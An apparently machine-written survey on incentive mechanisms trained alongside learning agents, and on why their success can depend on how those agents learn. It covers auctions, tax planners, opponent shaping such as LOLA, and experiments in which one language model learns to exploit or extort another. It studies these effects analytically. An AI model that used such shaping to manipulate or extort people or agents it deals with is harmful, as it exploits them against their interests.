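# Incentive mechanisms that work only because of how their training agents learn

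## Incentive compatibility and agents that learn

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that people who pursue their own interests still bring about a result somebody wants. A *mechanism* is a rule that maps what agents do or report to payments, penalties or allocations, such as a tax schedule, an auction or an employment contract. The *designer* sets the rule and is also called the principal, planner, seller or platform. Leonid Hurwicz founded the field in 1960 and added its central notion, incentive compatibility, in 1972, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for that year's economics prize.

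More recently, researchers have begun to tune mechanisms automatically. A program proposes a rule, simulated agents learn by trial and error how to do well under it, and the program adjusts the rule according to the outcome. Classical theory mostly assumes that agents choose what is best for them. Simulated agents learn to do so gradually, if at all, and a rule can score well because of how they learn. The rule may then fail with agents that have the same interests but learn differently.

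### A lever and a door

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a small game called Escape Room. In a version simplified here to two agents and one decision, agents A and B each go either to a lever or to a door, and the door opens only if the other agent pulls the lever. Leaving through the door earns 10, pulling the lever costs 1, and standing at a closed door earns nothing.

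An agent's *best response* is the behaviour that earns it the most, given the mechanism and what the others do. Without payments, A's best response is always the door, which earns it 10 instead of −1 if B pulls and 0 instead of −1 if B does not. Economists call this a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best whatever the others do. The same is true for B, so both stand at a closed door. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which every agent is playing a best response to the others. It is a poor one, because the pair could have earned 9 between them.

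Now the designer pays 1.1 to anyone who pulls, so that pulling nets 0.1. A does better to pull if B is at the door and better at the door if B pulls, so there are two equilibria in which one agent pulls and the other leaves. Yang and colleagues count the designer's payoff as the agents' own rewards minus the payments, which is 10 − 1 − 1.1 = 7.9 in both. But in a third equilibrium, each agent pulls with a probability of only 1%. The door is then worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, exactly what the lever nets, so neither agent gains by changing. The designer's expected payoff in this equilibrium is about 0.16.

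A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if the behaviour the designer wants is a best response for every agent. The flat payment of 1.1 meets this definition in a weak sense, because once A pulls and B leaves, neither does better by switching. Hurwicz's stricter notion required truthful reporting to be a dominant strategy. The later Bayesian version requires only that it be best on average, given what each agent expects of the others. The difference matters because, according to the Academy's paper, participants may end up in a worse equilibrium than the intended one.

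The designer of the lever game can meet the strict standard too. It offers B nothing, and offers A 1.1 if B is at the door and 11.1 if B also pulls. Pulling is now A's best choice whatever B does, and going to the door is B's best choice. The designer never pays the 11.1, because B has no reason to pull. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained contracts built on this principle for two agents that collect coins in a grid world. New agents that learned from scratch under the finished contracts followed the recommended actions in roughly 80 to 90% of states. Ivanov and colleagues found this surprisingly good and attributed it to the dominance property.

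### How a learner finds its best response

A reinforcement learner starts without knowing the payoffs. It acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts its *policy*, the rule that picks an action (or a probability for each action) in each situation. Q-learning is one of the simplest methods, and *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) gives a short account of it. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. When the action brings reward r and leads to a new state s′, the agent updates:

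Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the gap between what happened and what the agent expected. The *step size* α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that gap the agent corrects at once. The *discount factor* γ, also between 0 and 1, is the weight on later rewards. With γ = 0 the agent is *myopic*: it ignores how its present behaviour changes the terms it will face later. With γ near 1 it is *patient*. The agent must also sometimes try actions that look inferior, or it would never correct a wrong estimate. A common recipe is to take a random action with probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise, and an *exploration schedule* fixes how ε changes over time, usually downwards.

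The auction literature tends to use another family, *no-regret learners*, whose average payoff ends up close to that of the best fixed action in hindsight. Many of them are also *mean-based*, meaning they almost never play an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. The standard example is multiplicative weights. The agent keeps a weight on every action, raises the weights of actions that did well or would have done well, and picks actions with probability proportional to their weights.

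All of this is simplest when a single agent learns in a fixed environment. When several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment, so that environment keeps changing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes this point about a reduction of a game to a single-agent learning problem. The reduction is exact if the other agents are stationary, but simultaneous learning necessarily violates that assumption.

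### Two nested problems

W(m, L) denotes the designer's payoff when agents with learning rule L face mechanism m. Tuning a mechanism consists of two nested problems. In the outer problem, the designer chooses m to maximise W(m, L), and in the inner problem, the agents adapt to whatever m they face.

One way to handle the inner problem is to assume that it is solved. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) requires the agents' behaviour to be an equilibrium of the game the mechanism creates, so L drops out of the problem. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) requires each agent to play a best response to the payments it receives. This requirement does not settle what an agent does when several actions are equally good. In the lever game, a payment of exactly 1 for pulling the lever leaves A indifferent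 when B is at the door. A designer can assume that agents break such ties in its favour or prepare for the opposite, and the algorithm of Wei and colleagues assumes the former. A designer who does the same in the lever game sets the payment at 1, and A may still not pull the lever.

Real learners take time to solve the inner problem, so the designer has to decide how long to wait before changing the mechanism. Ideally, according to Yang and colleagues, the designer would fix the mechanism, let the agents converge, measure the result, change the mechanism once, and start again. They reject this because it requires far too much training, and instead update the designer after every policy update by the agents. Ivanov and colleagues solve the agent's problem before each change of contract. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) let both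 sides update continually, but shrink the designer's steps faster than the agents', so that the ratio of the designer's step size to the agents' goes to zero. In the long run, the agents have in effect settled before the incentive changes again.

Maheshwari and colleagues call their mechanism agnostic to the learning rule. This holds under their assumptions, which include a unique equilibrium for every incentive and a learning rule that converges to it. The second assumption is restrictive. An agent with an *uncoupled* learning rule uses its own payoffs and the observed play of others, but doesn't know the others' payoffs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* recounts the result that no uncoupled rule that is also deterministic, memoryless and fixed over time converges to Nash equilibrium in general. A designer therefore cannot always wait for the agents to converge.

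*Co-training*, tuning the mechanism while the agents are still learning to respond to it, also changes what the designer measures. After convergence, the score reflects the agents' response to m, but during co-training it partly reflects their response to some earlier mechanism. Yang and colleagues observed this in a simulated economy taken from the AI Economist, an earlier system that trained a tax planner and taxpayers together. The agents first learned to work, trade and build without taxes. Then a tax designer began setting taxes, scored on productivity multiplied by equality. In the run that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the score peaked as early as episode 1,300, when heavy taxes on the skilled agents had made incomes nearly equal after redistribution but productivity had not yet fallen in response. The score then collapsed, reaching its lowest point near episode 8,900, and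 recovered only after the designer had changed the tax schedule. Stopping at the peak would have kept a schedule whose score was about to fall as the agents adapted to it.

### A working definition of learner dependence

Learner dependence is the size of the fall when other learners take over:

D(m) = W(m, L_train) − min W(m, L), with the minimum over all L in a class C

L_train is the learning rule of the *training agents*, the learners that faced the mechanism while the designer was tuning it. C is a stated class of learning rules and planners that have the same interests as the training agents. The name and the formula are working definitions adopted here and are not standard in the literature. If C includes L_train, D cannot be negative. A small D does not by itself show that a mechanism is good, since a mechanism that fails with every learner has a D of zero.

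Under the flat payment of 1.1, the designer gets 7.9 when the training agents have settled into one puller and one leaver. If C also contains pairs of identical planners who cannot tell which of them is supposed to pull, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is the one where each pulls with probability 1%. The designer's payoff then falls to 0.16, so D is about 7.7. The contract that makes pulling dominant for A has D = 0 for any class of agents that play their dominant strategies.

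The result therefore depends on C, which is easy to make too broad or too narrow. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) studies learning rules that steer a group to the outcome with the highest total payoff when each player sees only its own payoffs. A single player who acts at random, or always repeats one action, can change the outcome the others reach, and no rule of this type is robust to such a player in every game. If C admits arbitrary behaviour, nearly every mechanism that involves several agents will look dependent. But C should surely include the rules that an agent would profit from adopting. The same paper shows that under any such welfare-maximising rule, some player in some game gains by switching to another rule. In the example behind the proof, the player earns 0.5 by following the rule and 0.8 by abandoning it.

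Well-known classes of learning algorithms also exclude some widely used ones. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) covers several common kinds of learner but not Q-learning, whose agents can collude because they can give up a gain now for a larger one later. A designer who tested a pricing rule only on agents using multiplicative weights would miss this possibility of collusion.

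The discount factor, γ, could be classed as part of an agent's preferences or as part of its learning rule. Economists usually count patience as a preference, so a patient agent has different interests from a myopic one. In simulations, however, the experimenter typically picks γ for training, and that choice is little evidence of how patient the agents who later face the mechanism will be. This report therefore treats γ as part of the learning rule.

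A mechanism can also fail because costs or the environment have changed, regardless of how the agent learns. If the cost of pulling the lever rises to 1.5, a payment of 1.1 fails with every learner. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) gives bidders in an auction a new move, paying each other on the side, which can reduce the seller's revenue to zero. Measuring D therefore means holding payoffs and environment fixed and changing only the learner, which takes some care. The agents in the model of Wei and colleagues differ in rewards, in how their actions change the state and in discount factor all at once, so a mechanism that fails on a new agent may have failed for any of these reasons.

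### Four cases

Incentive compatibility and success with the training agents are separate questions, and two ordinary auctions are enough to fill all four combinations.

| | Good revenue with the training agents | Poor revenue with the training agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Incentive compatible** | Second-price auction; the lower bidder learns faster | Second-price auction; both learn at the same rate |
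| **Not incentive compatible** | First-price auction; mean-based bidders | First-price auction; no-regret bidders on a schedule of low bids |

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which makes bidding one's true value a dominant strategy. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, had two multiplicative-weights agents with values of 1 and 0.5 bid against each other repeatedly. The average price was about 0.27, whereas truthful bids would have given a price of 0.5. The stronger agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 and wins every time, after which any bid up to its value earns the weaker agent nothing. Bidding truthfully is still never worse than bidding anything else, but it is no better for an agent that always loses, so the weaker agent has no incentive to raise its bids to its value.

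Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, then showed that whether the runner-up learns to bid truthfully depends on the bidders' relative learning rates. If the winner's learning rate is at least as high as the runner-up's, the runner-up keeps underbidding however long the auction runs. If the runner-up learns strictly faster, its bids converge to its true value. The auction, the values and the interests are the same in both cases, so the outcome of an incentive-compatible auction can still depend on how the bidders learn. Aggarwal and colleagues also showed that mean-based learners do converge to truthful bidding in randomised auctions where the truthful bid is strictly better than any other.

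In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so a truthful bidder never makes a profit and the auction is not incentive compatible. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that if two mean-based no-regret learners converge, the price approaches the lower of their two values. In their simulations with both values at 1, the bids climbed to 1, though very slowly. Other no-regret learners can keep the price lower. Suppose both agents bid 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often, always matching each other's bid, and each switches to an ordinary learning rule if the other deviates. Each earns about 0.27 a round, and no fixed bid would have earned more. The seller's average price is 0.46. With such agents in C, this auction has a D of about 0.54, more than half of the price of 1 that the seller got from the mean-based learners.

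The lower left cell is the dangerous one, because a mechanism that succeeds in training without being incentive compatible produces good results until other agents arrive. When an incentive-compatible mechanism fails in training, the designer at least sees the failure. Yang and colleagues argue that incentive compatibility does not generally apply to complex simulations, because the agents may have no fixed private preferences to report and because the aim is to study behaviour over time instead of equilibria. This is a fair point about truthful reporting. But the broader question of whether an agent could do better by behaving differently under the finished rule still has an answer in every such simulation.

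### Slow adaptation, myopia and exploration

Three features of a learner account for most of what happens in the cases that follow, and the lever game shows each on a small scale. B stays at the door throughout these examples.

An agent adapts slowly when its step size is small. Suppose A is myopic and has learned that pulling nets 0.1, and the designer then stops paying. A's estimate turns negative after one unpaid pull if its step size is 0.1, but only after ten if its step size is 0.01. The designer collects 9 from each unpaid pull. A designer can exploit a related lag on a larger scale with *free-fall contracts*, which pay generously for a while and then nothing.

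Myopia matters when an agent's current behaviour affects later offers. Suppose the designer offers A 1.1 each round but permanently raises the offer to 3 if A ever refuses. A myopic agent accepts 1.1 forever. An agent that looks ahead can accept and net 0.1 every round, or refuse and get nothing now but net 2 in every later round. It refuses if its discount factor exceeds 0.05, which requires very little patience. The designer's payoff then falls from 7.9 to 6 a round.

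Whether an agent discovers an incentive depends on how it explores. Suppose A learned before any payments existed that pulling costs 1. It will discover a payment introduced later if it still tries a random action now and then, but not if its exploration rate has fallen to zero. Exploration also affects the outcome of the second-price auction. Kolumbus and Nisan contrast their price of 0.27 with earlier work in which all the agents first spent a long phase bidding at random and did learn to bid their true values.

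## Designers trained on the agents' next learning steps

A designer that adjusts a mechanism while agents are learning sees the effect of a change only after the agents have updated their policies. Several methods deal with this delay by including a model of those updates, whether one or a long series, in the designer's training. The designer therefore learns what works on agents that update as the model assumes.

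### Looking one update ahead

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, studied pairs of learners in simple games where each player either cooperates or defects. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, so defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does. A planner observes the actions and hands out rewards or punishments. Its goal is welfare, the sum of what the players earn from the game, excluding the planner's rewards and punishments.

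Today's payments therefore do nothing for today's welfare. They matter only because they change what the players learn to do next. Baumann and colleagues assume that each player learns by gradient ascent, which means taking a small step in whatever direction raises its expected income fastest. Write θᵢ for the parameters of player i's policy, Vᵢ for its expected payoff from the game, Pᵢ for its expected payment and α for its step size. The step is

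Δθᵢ = α ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Pᵢ)

where ∇ᵢ is the derivative with respect to θᵢ. The planner maximises welfare V as it will be after this step. If the steps are small,

V(θ + Δθ) ≈ V(θ) + Σᵢ (Δθᵢ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV(θ)

The planner's own parameters, φ, appear on the right-hand side only inside the payments. The direction in which the planner should move φ is therefore

α Σᵢ (∇φ∇ᵢPᵢ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV

For each player, the formula multiplies the effect of a payment on the player's next step by the effect of that step on welfare.

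Suppose that the planner can only pay a flat bonus b for cooperating, and that a player cooperates with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the form Baumann and colleagues use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player who cooperates adds 2 to the total whatever the other does. That player's term in the formula is 2α[p(1 − p)]², which is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the planner keeps raising the bonus. Nothing in the formula changes at b = 1, the point above which a player earns more by cooperating than by defecting. The bonus is limited only by a cap of 3 on payments and a small charge for making them, which outweighs the term as p approaches 1 and the term nearly vanishes.

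The full planner behaved similarly. It first rewarded cooperation, and the players learned to cooperate. Once defection was rare, punishing defectors required smaller total incentives than rewarding cooperators, so the planner stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and the total incentives it gave per round shrank towards zero.

| Probability that both players cooperate | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
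|---|---|---|---|
| After 4,000 episodes without a planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| After 4,000 episodes with a planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 episodes after switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

In Chicken, the best reply is to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. In Stag Hunt, the best reply is to do whatever the other player does.

### Switching the planner off

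Measuring D requires changing the learners while keeping the game fixed. The bottom row therefore doesn't test learner dependence, because switching the planner off changes the game and leaves the learners the same.

Baumann and colleagues describe a player's motives to defect with two numbers. *Greed* is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and *fear* is the loss it avoids by defecting against a defector. Both are 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the payments soon pushed both below zero, so a player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. If the planner then froze its payments, any learner able to find its dominant action would cooperate, however fast it learns or far ahead it looks. Removing the payments makes defection dominant again, and any competent self-interested learner would produce the fall in cooperation to 0.48%.

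The Stag Hunt result is the more fragile one in this respect, because its 99.6% depends on agents that carry over what they learned under the payments. In that game, cooperating is the better choice only if the other player cooperates more than half the time. The trained pair was cooperating 99% of the time when the planner left, so both kept cooperating. A new pair starting at 25%, as all the players in these experiments did, would slide to mutual defection (top row of the table).

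Agents could also manipulate a planner that keeps adapting. The planner rewards cooperation while it is rare and stops when it becomes common, so a patient player that understood this might defect often enough to keep receiving the bonus. The experiments by Baumann and colleagues could not detect this because their learners had a single parameter and no memory, and so could not find such a strategy.

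Their planner also needs a lot of inside information. It reached the figures in the table using exact values for the effects of each policy change. When it used estimates from sampled play instead, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, though it held at 96.0% in Stag Hunt. Average payments per round rose at least fourfold in all three games, including from 0.77 to 3.31 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

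### MetaGrad

Yang and colleagues' method, MetaGrad, also looks one update ahead, but it measures the result, whereas Baumann and colleagues extrapolate it. The agents play under the current incentives, and each updates its policy once. They then play again, and the designer scores welfare on these new games. To decide how to change the incentives, the designer multiplies the derivative of the agents' new policies with respect to the incentives by the derivative of the welfare score with respect to those policies. It gets the first of these from a replica of the agents' update, so it needs their parameters, gradients and learning rule. Yang and colleagues suggest that a designer without this access could fit imitation models to the agents' behaviour.

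They tested MetaGrad on larger versions of the lever game. With five agents, two of whom must pull the lever, the best possible result for the designer is about 26, because three agents earn 10 each, pulling costs 2 in all, and the payments total slightly more than 2. With ten agents and five pullers, it is about 40. MetaGrad reached both. An ordinary reinforcement learner in the designer's role failed in seven of eight runs, because its reward in any one game carries no information about the incentives it set in that game. The successful run happened to share its random seed with the search that had picked the settings. In a two-agent version, Baumann and colleagues' planner learned more slowly than MetaGrad and became unstable.

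The second test was Cleanup, a grid world in which agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and an agent that clears waste leaves the apples to the other. Under MetaGrad, one agent cleaned in return for incentives while the other picked apples, and welfare was high. Under the ordinary learner, both agents competed for apples and cleaned only occasionally.

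The Escape Room result might not hold for other kinds of agents. The designer could pay at most 2 for an action, and its payment schedule did not distinguish between agents. It therefore could not offer the contract that makes pulling dominant in the two-agent lever game, which has to pay more than 11 in one case. Without that contract, the good outcome requires the agents to sort themselves into pullers and leavers, which the gradient learners did as small random differences between them grew. Another group of gradient learners would probably do the same, but identical planners that reason their way to an equilibrium might not, for the reason given earlier for the flat payment of 1.1.

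A one-update horizon is also short for a tax, because a tax's effect on work builds up slowly. The short horizon probably contributed to the early welfare peak in the simulated economy.

### Whether incentive compatibility applies to simulations

Yang and colleagues say that agents may have no private preferences to report. This is true in Escape Room, where everyone knows the payoffs, but not in the simulated economy, their largest experiment. The tax planner there observes incomes and trades but not the agents' skills or utility functions. Setting taxes for people whose abilities the government cannot observe is a classic problem of private information, and a skilled agent that earns less to pay less tax is in effect misreporting its skill.

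Their argument that preferences are not fixed, because the designer keeps changing an incentive in the agent's reward, confuses preferences with total reward. What an agent finally receives depends on the rule in every mechanism, including a plain auction. The agent's own part of the reward (10 for leaving, −1 for pulling, a fixed taste for coins over labour) stays the same throughout training, and the incentive is also fixed once the designer stops updating it.

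Setting equilibria aside is reasonable for a study of dynamics, but Yang and colleagues also present finished tax schedules and compare them with the US federal one. In their formal statement of the problem, each agent maximises its own return under the designer's incentives. They could check whether an agent has done so by freezing the incentives and the other agents' policies, retraining that agent from scratch, and seeing whether it earns more than before. Their evaluations instead used the agents that had trained alongside the designer.

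### Scoring the whole learning path

In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) had the designer look ahead over many updates instead of one. In an inner training loop, participants start from random policies and take a set number of gradient steps while the mechanism stays fixed. In the outer loop, the designer adjusts the mechanism to raise its total payoff over all those steps, then starts again with new participants. One version computes the effect of each adjustment by differentiating through the entire learning path. The other, which needs no access to the participants, tries 256 slightly altered copies of the mechanism and moves towards those that did well.

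In the first set of tests, the mechanism was one player's strategy in a repeated two-player game, and the participant learned for 50 steps. Across twelve games, the trained strategy did as well as the best of several standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. It did clearly better than all of them in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The second test is closer to a real mechanism. Four participants with unequal endowments each choose what share of their endowment to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the mechanism divides all of it among them. Participants learned for 10 steps, and the designer's payoff was their average income. The trained rule beat four alternatives, including one that divides the pool in proportion to contributions.

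Under the proportional rule, a participant who puts in 1 gets back 1.6 whatever the others do, so contributing everything is a dominant strategy. If everyone does so, total income is 1.6 times total endowments, the most that any division of the pool can produce. The trained rule can therefore have beaten the proportional rule only while the simulated participants were still learning to contribute. They learn slowly under the proportional rule. With the step size of 0.1 that Balaguer and colleagues used, a participant with an endowment of 0.3 raises its contribution by 1.8 percentage points of that endowment per step, or 18 points over the whole run. Contributions rise faster under a rule that makes income depend more steeply on them, for example by letting participants win each other's money. If participants chose their best response from the first round, the trained rule could at most match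 the proportional rule.

The rule can still be useful, because real groups take time to learn and a designer may well care about income during that time. But its lead over the proportional rule depends on how quickly the participants learn, so a designer who expects quick learners has no reason to prefer it.

### Ten rounds with people

Balaguer and colleagues then tested the rules on people, in 236 groups of four. Each group played a ten-round game under equal division, then another under each of two further rules in varying order. Participants earned a bonus that grew with their income. The trained rule again did best, at a level consistent with the simulations.

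Testing the rule on people changes the type of learner, which few studies of trained mechanisms attempt. People do not follow gradients, and these participants had read a tutorial and could think ahead. The rule also stayed fixed and divided each round's pool based only on that round's contributions, so a patient participant could not influence the terms of later rounds and could at most try to influence the other three participants.

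The designer had optimised the rule for ten learning steps, and the trial also stopped after ten rounds, so it does not show how the groups would have behaved later. If people had worked out the proportional rule by round fifteen, they would then have contributed everything, and the trained rule's lead would have disappeared. Somebody might also eventually have found a way to exploit the trained rule.

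There are also two smaller problems. First, when a participant dropped out, random choices replaced theirs. Balaguer and colleagues removed these choices, which made up 39% of all responses, from the analysis, but the remaining members had still played with a random partner, whose contributions affected their incomes and perhaps their behaviour. Second, every group had already played under equal division before it played under the rules being tested. In *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, an overview of DeepMind's work in this area, Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) list such after-effects of early rules among the difficulties of mechanisms that adapt to their participants.

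### An opponent that is not a naive learner

Baumann and colleagues took the idea for their planner from *opponent shaping*, in which one player steers what another learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first such method, LOLA. A LOLA player assumes that its opponent is a *naive learner*, which takes a gradient step on its own payoff and treats the other players as fixed. The LOLA player then chooses its own update to maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after the opponent's assumed step.

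*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) puts this in a general form. The opponent has some internal state, such as its policy parameters or its beliefs, and updates it by a known rule. The shaper's gradient is the sum of a direct term, which is the effect of its own behaviour on its payoff, and a shaping term, which is the effect that runs through the opponent's update. If the shaper assumes the wrong update rule, the shaping term is wrong but the direct term is still right. The planners of Baumann and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues are more vulnerable to this error because payments have no direct effect on welfare. Apart from the cost of paying, their entire learning signal comes through the shaping term.

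Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Two naive learners got −1.99 each. A LOLA player got −1.28 against a naive learner, which got −1.54. Two LOLA players got −1.04 each, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, although each wrongly assumed the other was naive. A more elaborate learner correctly assumed that its opponent used LOLA, but gained nothing from doing so and got −1.17. Foerster and colleagues found these results encouraging but noted that all the challengers used gradients, and that an adversary searching more widely might still exploit LOLA.

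Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, found a game where the false assumption hurts both players. Two riders on a tandem face in opposite directions and push with forces x and y. Each wants to pedal its own way, but both suffer when the forces don't cancel. Their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, and if they push equally hard, each has a loss of 0. Two LOLA riders push harder because each expects the other to give way, behaviour that Letcher and colleagues call arrogant. With a step size of 0.1, they settle at x + y = 4/3, and each has a loss of about 0.44.

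In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this by giving each player a correct model of the other. They trained pairs of update rules to be *consistent*, meaning that each rule is the right shaping response to the other player's actual rule. The consistent rules worked over a wider range of step sizes than LOLA did. But Willi and colleagues proved that consistent rules can still push the tandem riders away from every stable resting point, so the arrogance does not come only from a mistaken view of the opponent.

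Willi and colleagues' results also depended heavily on the *look-ahead rate*, the step size that a shaper attributes to its opponent. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every method they tried ended in mutual defection at a rate of 0.03, while the consistent rules came close to full cooperation at a rate of 1. They always set the look-ahead rate equal to the opponent's real step size. A designer facing unknown agents has to guess that step size, and they did not test the effect of guessing wrong.

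LookAhead drops the shaping term, so its agents predict the opponent's step without trying to influence it. Letcher and colleagues proved that LookAhead converges near stable points in all games with smooth losses, provided the steps are small enough. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, however, LookAhead agents mostly defect, because the shaping term that causes LOLA's failure on the tandem also produces its cooperation. Letcher and colleagues' own method, Stable Opponent Shaping, reduces the term where it threatens convergence. It matched LOLA's cooperation and avoided its failure on the tandem.

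### Language models as learners

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one language model can shape how another learns. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with two billion parameters, and both were trained by reinforcement learning. The opponent updated after every 20 rounds, and the shaper updated only after the opponent had updated five times. The shaper's prompt included a running count of past outcomes, but it had no access to the opponent's parameters or learning rule.

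| Average reward per round | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The first row is an extreme case of learner dependence. Mutual defection gives each player 1, so an opponent that always defected would get at least 1 per round. The trained opponent got 0.10. If it had simply defected, the shaper could have received at most 1, almost 3 less than it did. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the opponent could have secured an average of zero by choosing at random. The Stag Hunt result is different because both players hunt stag and neither can gain by switching, so even an opponent that understood the game perfectly would have no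 reason to change.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested the shaper against varied opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it earned between 3.95 and 3.99 against all of them. But the opponents had the same model and learning algorithm and differed only in how often they cooperated at the start, and the shaper trained anew against each. The experiment shows that shaping works from several starting points, but not whether an already trained shaper would work on another kind of learner.

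Larger models may not be safer. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) had language models play a hider-seeker game against several kinds of opponent, including one that models how the other player learns. Against that opponent, the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored worse than the 3-billion version in both roles. Success also transferred poorly. A model trained against that opponent scored +1.9 as seeker and −14.7 as hider when matched with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

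### Shapers that know less about their opponents

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) try to do without a built-in model of the opponent's updates. They argue that such models are rigid, and inconsistent when the opponent is also a shaper. They trained agents that read the whole history of a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma before each move. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy, without being told which kind of opponent it faced.

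These agents came to cooperate with one another, and Weis and colleagues traced how in separate experiments. An agent trained only on the fixed strategies learned to recognise its opponent and adapt within a single game. They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, defecting often enough to profit while keeping it cooperative. Other agents can therefore still shape an agent with frozen parameters if it can adapt during play, as language models can. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

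The result depended heavily on how the agents had trained. They ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues told them at the start whom they were facing, and also when they trained only against each other, without the fixed strategies. The payoffs were identical in all three cases.

Other methods shape an opponent using estimates of what it values. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies one of these, Advantage Alignment, to investment decisions. When an agent's past choices have turned out well for itself, the method gives extra weight to actions that benefit another agent. It extends to more than two agents with only partial information. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that Advantage Alignment needs information about the opponent at every update, as do LOLA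 and Best Response Shaping, which trains against an approximate best response.

Lee and colleagues avoid this by training a small network to act as the update rule. After each match, the network takes the agent's experience and its own payoff table as input and outputs changes to the agent's policy. Training adjusts the network to maximize the agent's payoff over a lifetime of 100 matches. After training, the network stays fixed, and its only information about the opponent is the moves it observes. The learned rule had the highest average score in a tournament against established shaping methods, some of which could observe their opponents' policies or parameters.

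The assumptions about learners are now built into the choice of training opponents. In the first stage, 40% of the weight was on games against copies of the rule itself, 40% on games against naive gradient learners, and the rest on games against opponents that nearly always chose the same action. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a high score against these opponents does not show that the rule can withstand one trained specifically to beat it. They therefore added six rounds in which they trained an exploiter against the current rule, added it to the population and continued training. Unlike a naive learner, the exploiter could see the agent's current policy before choosing its own.

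## Payments that profit from slow adaptation

A designer can profit from the way an agent learns without modelling the agent's updates. Knowing that the agent judges each action by its total payoff so far may be enough. If an action has paid well for a long time, such an agent keeps choosing it after the payments stop, and the designer gets the work without paying for it.

### Learners that average over the past

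In the lever game, suppose that B stays at the door and the designer pays A 1.1 per pull for 1,000 rounds, then nothing. A has then earned a net total of 100 from pulling, and each unpaid pull subtracts 1. If A compares totals, it keeps pulling for another 100 rounds. A Q-learner with a step size of 0.01 would stop after ten unpaid rounds, however long the designer had paid it, because its estimate gives old rounds less and less weight.

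Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, introduced the formal definition of a mean-based learner. Let T be the number of rounds in the whole interaction and σᵢ(t) the total payoff that action i would have earned up to round t. A learner is mean-based with tolerance δ if, whenever

σᵢ(t) < σⱼ(t) − δT

for some other action j, it plays i in round t with a probability of at most δ. It is mean-based without qualification if δ goes to zero as T grows.

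Multiplicative weights meets this definition because an action's weight grows exponentially with its total payoff times the step size. With 10,000 rounds and a step size of 0.01, an action whose total payoff is 500 below the highest gets less than 1% of the top action's weight. Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, which adds random noise to the totals and plays the action with the highest result, also meets the definition. Common variants of EXP3, a relative of multiplicative weights for agents that see only the payoff of the action they took, do too. In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) note that these algorithms remain mean-based when their step size changes over time, as long as it stays well above 1/T.

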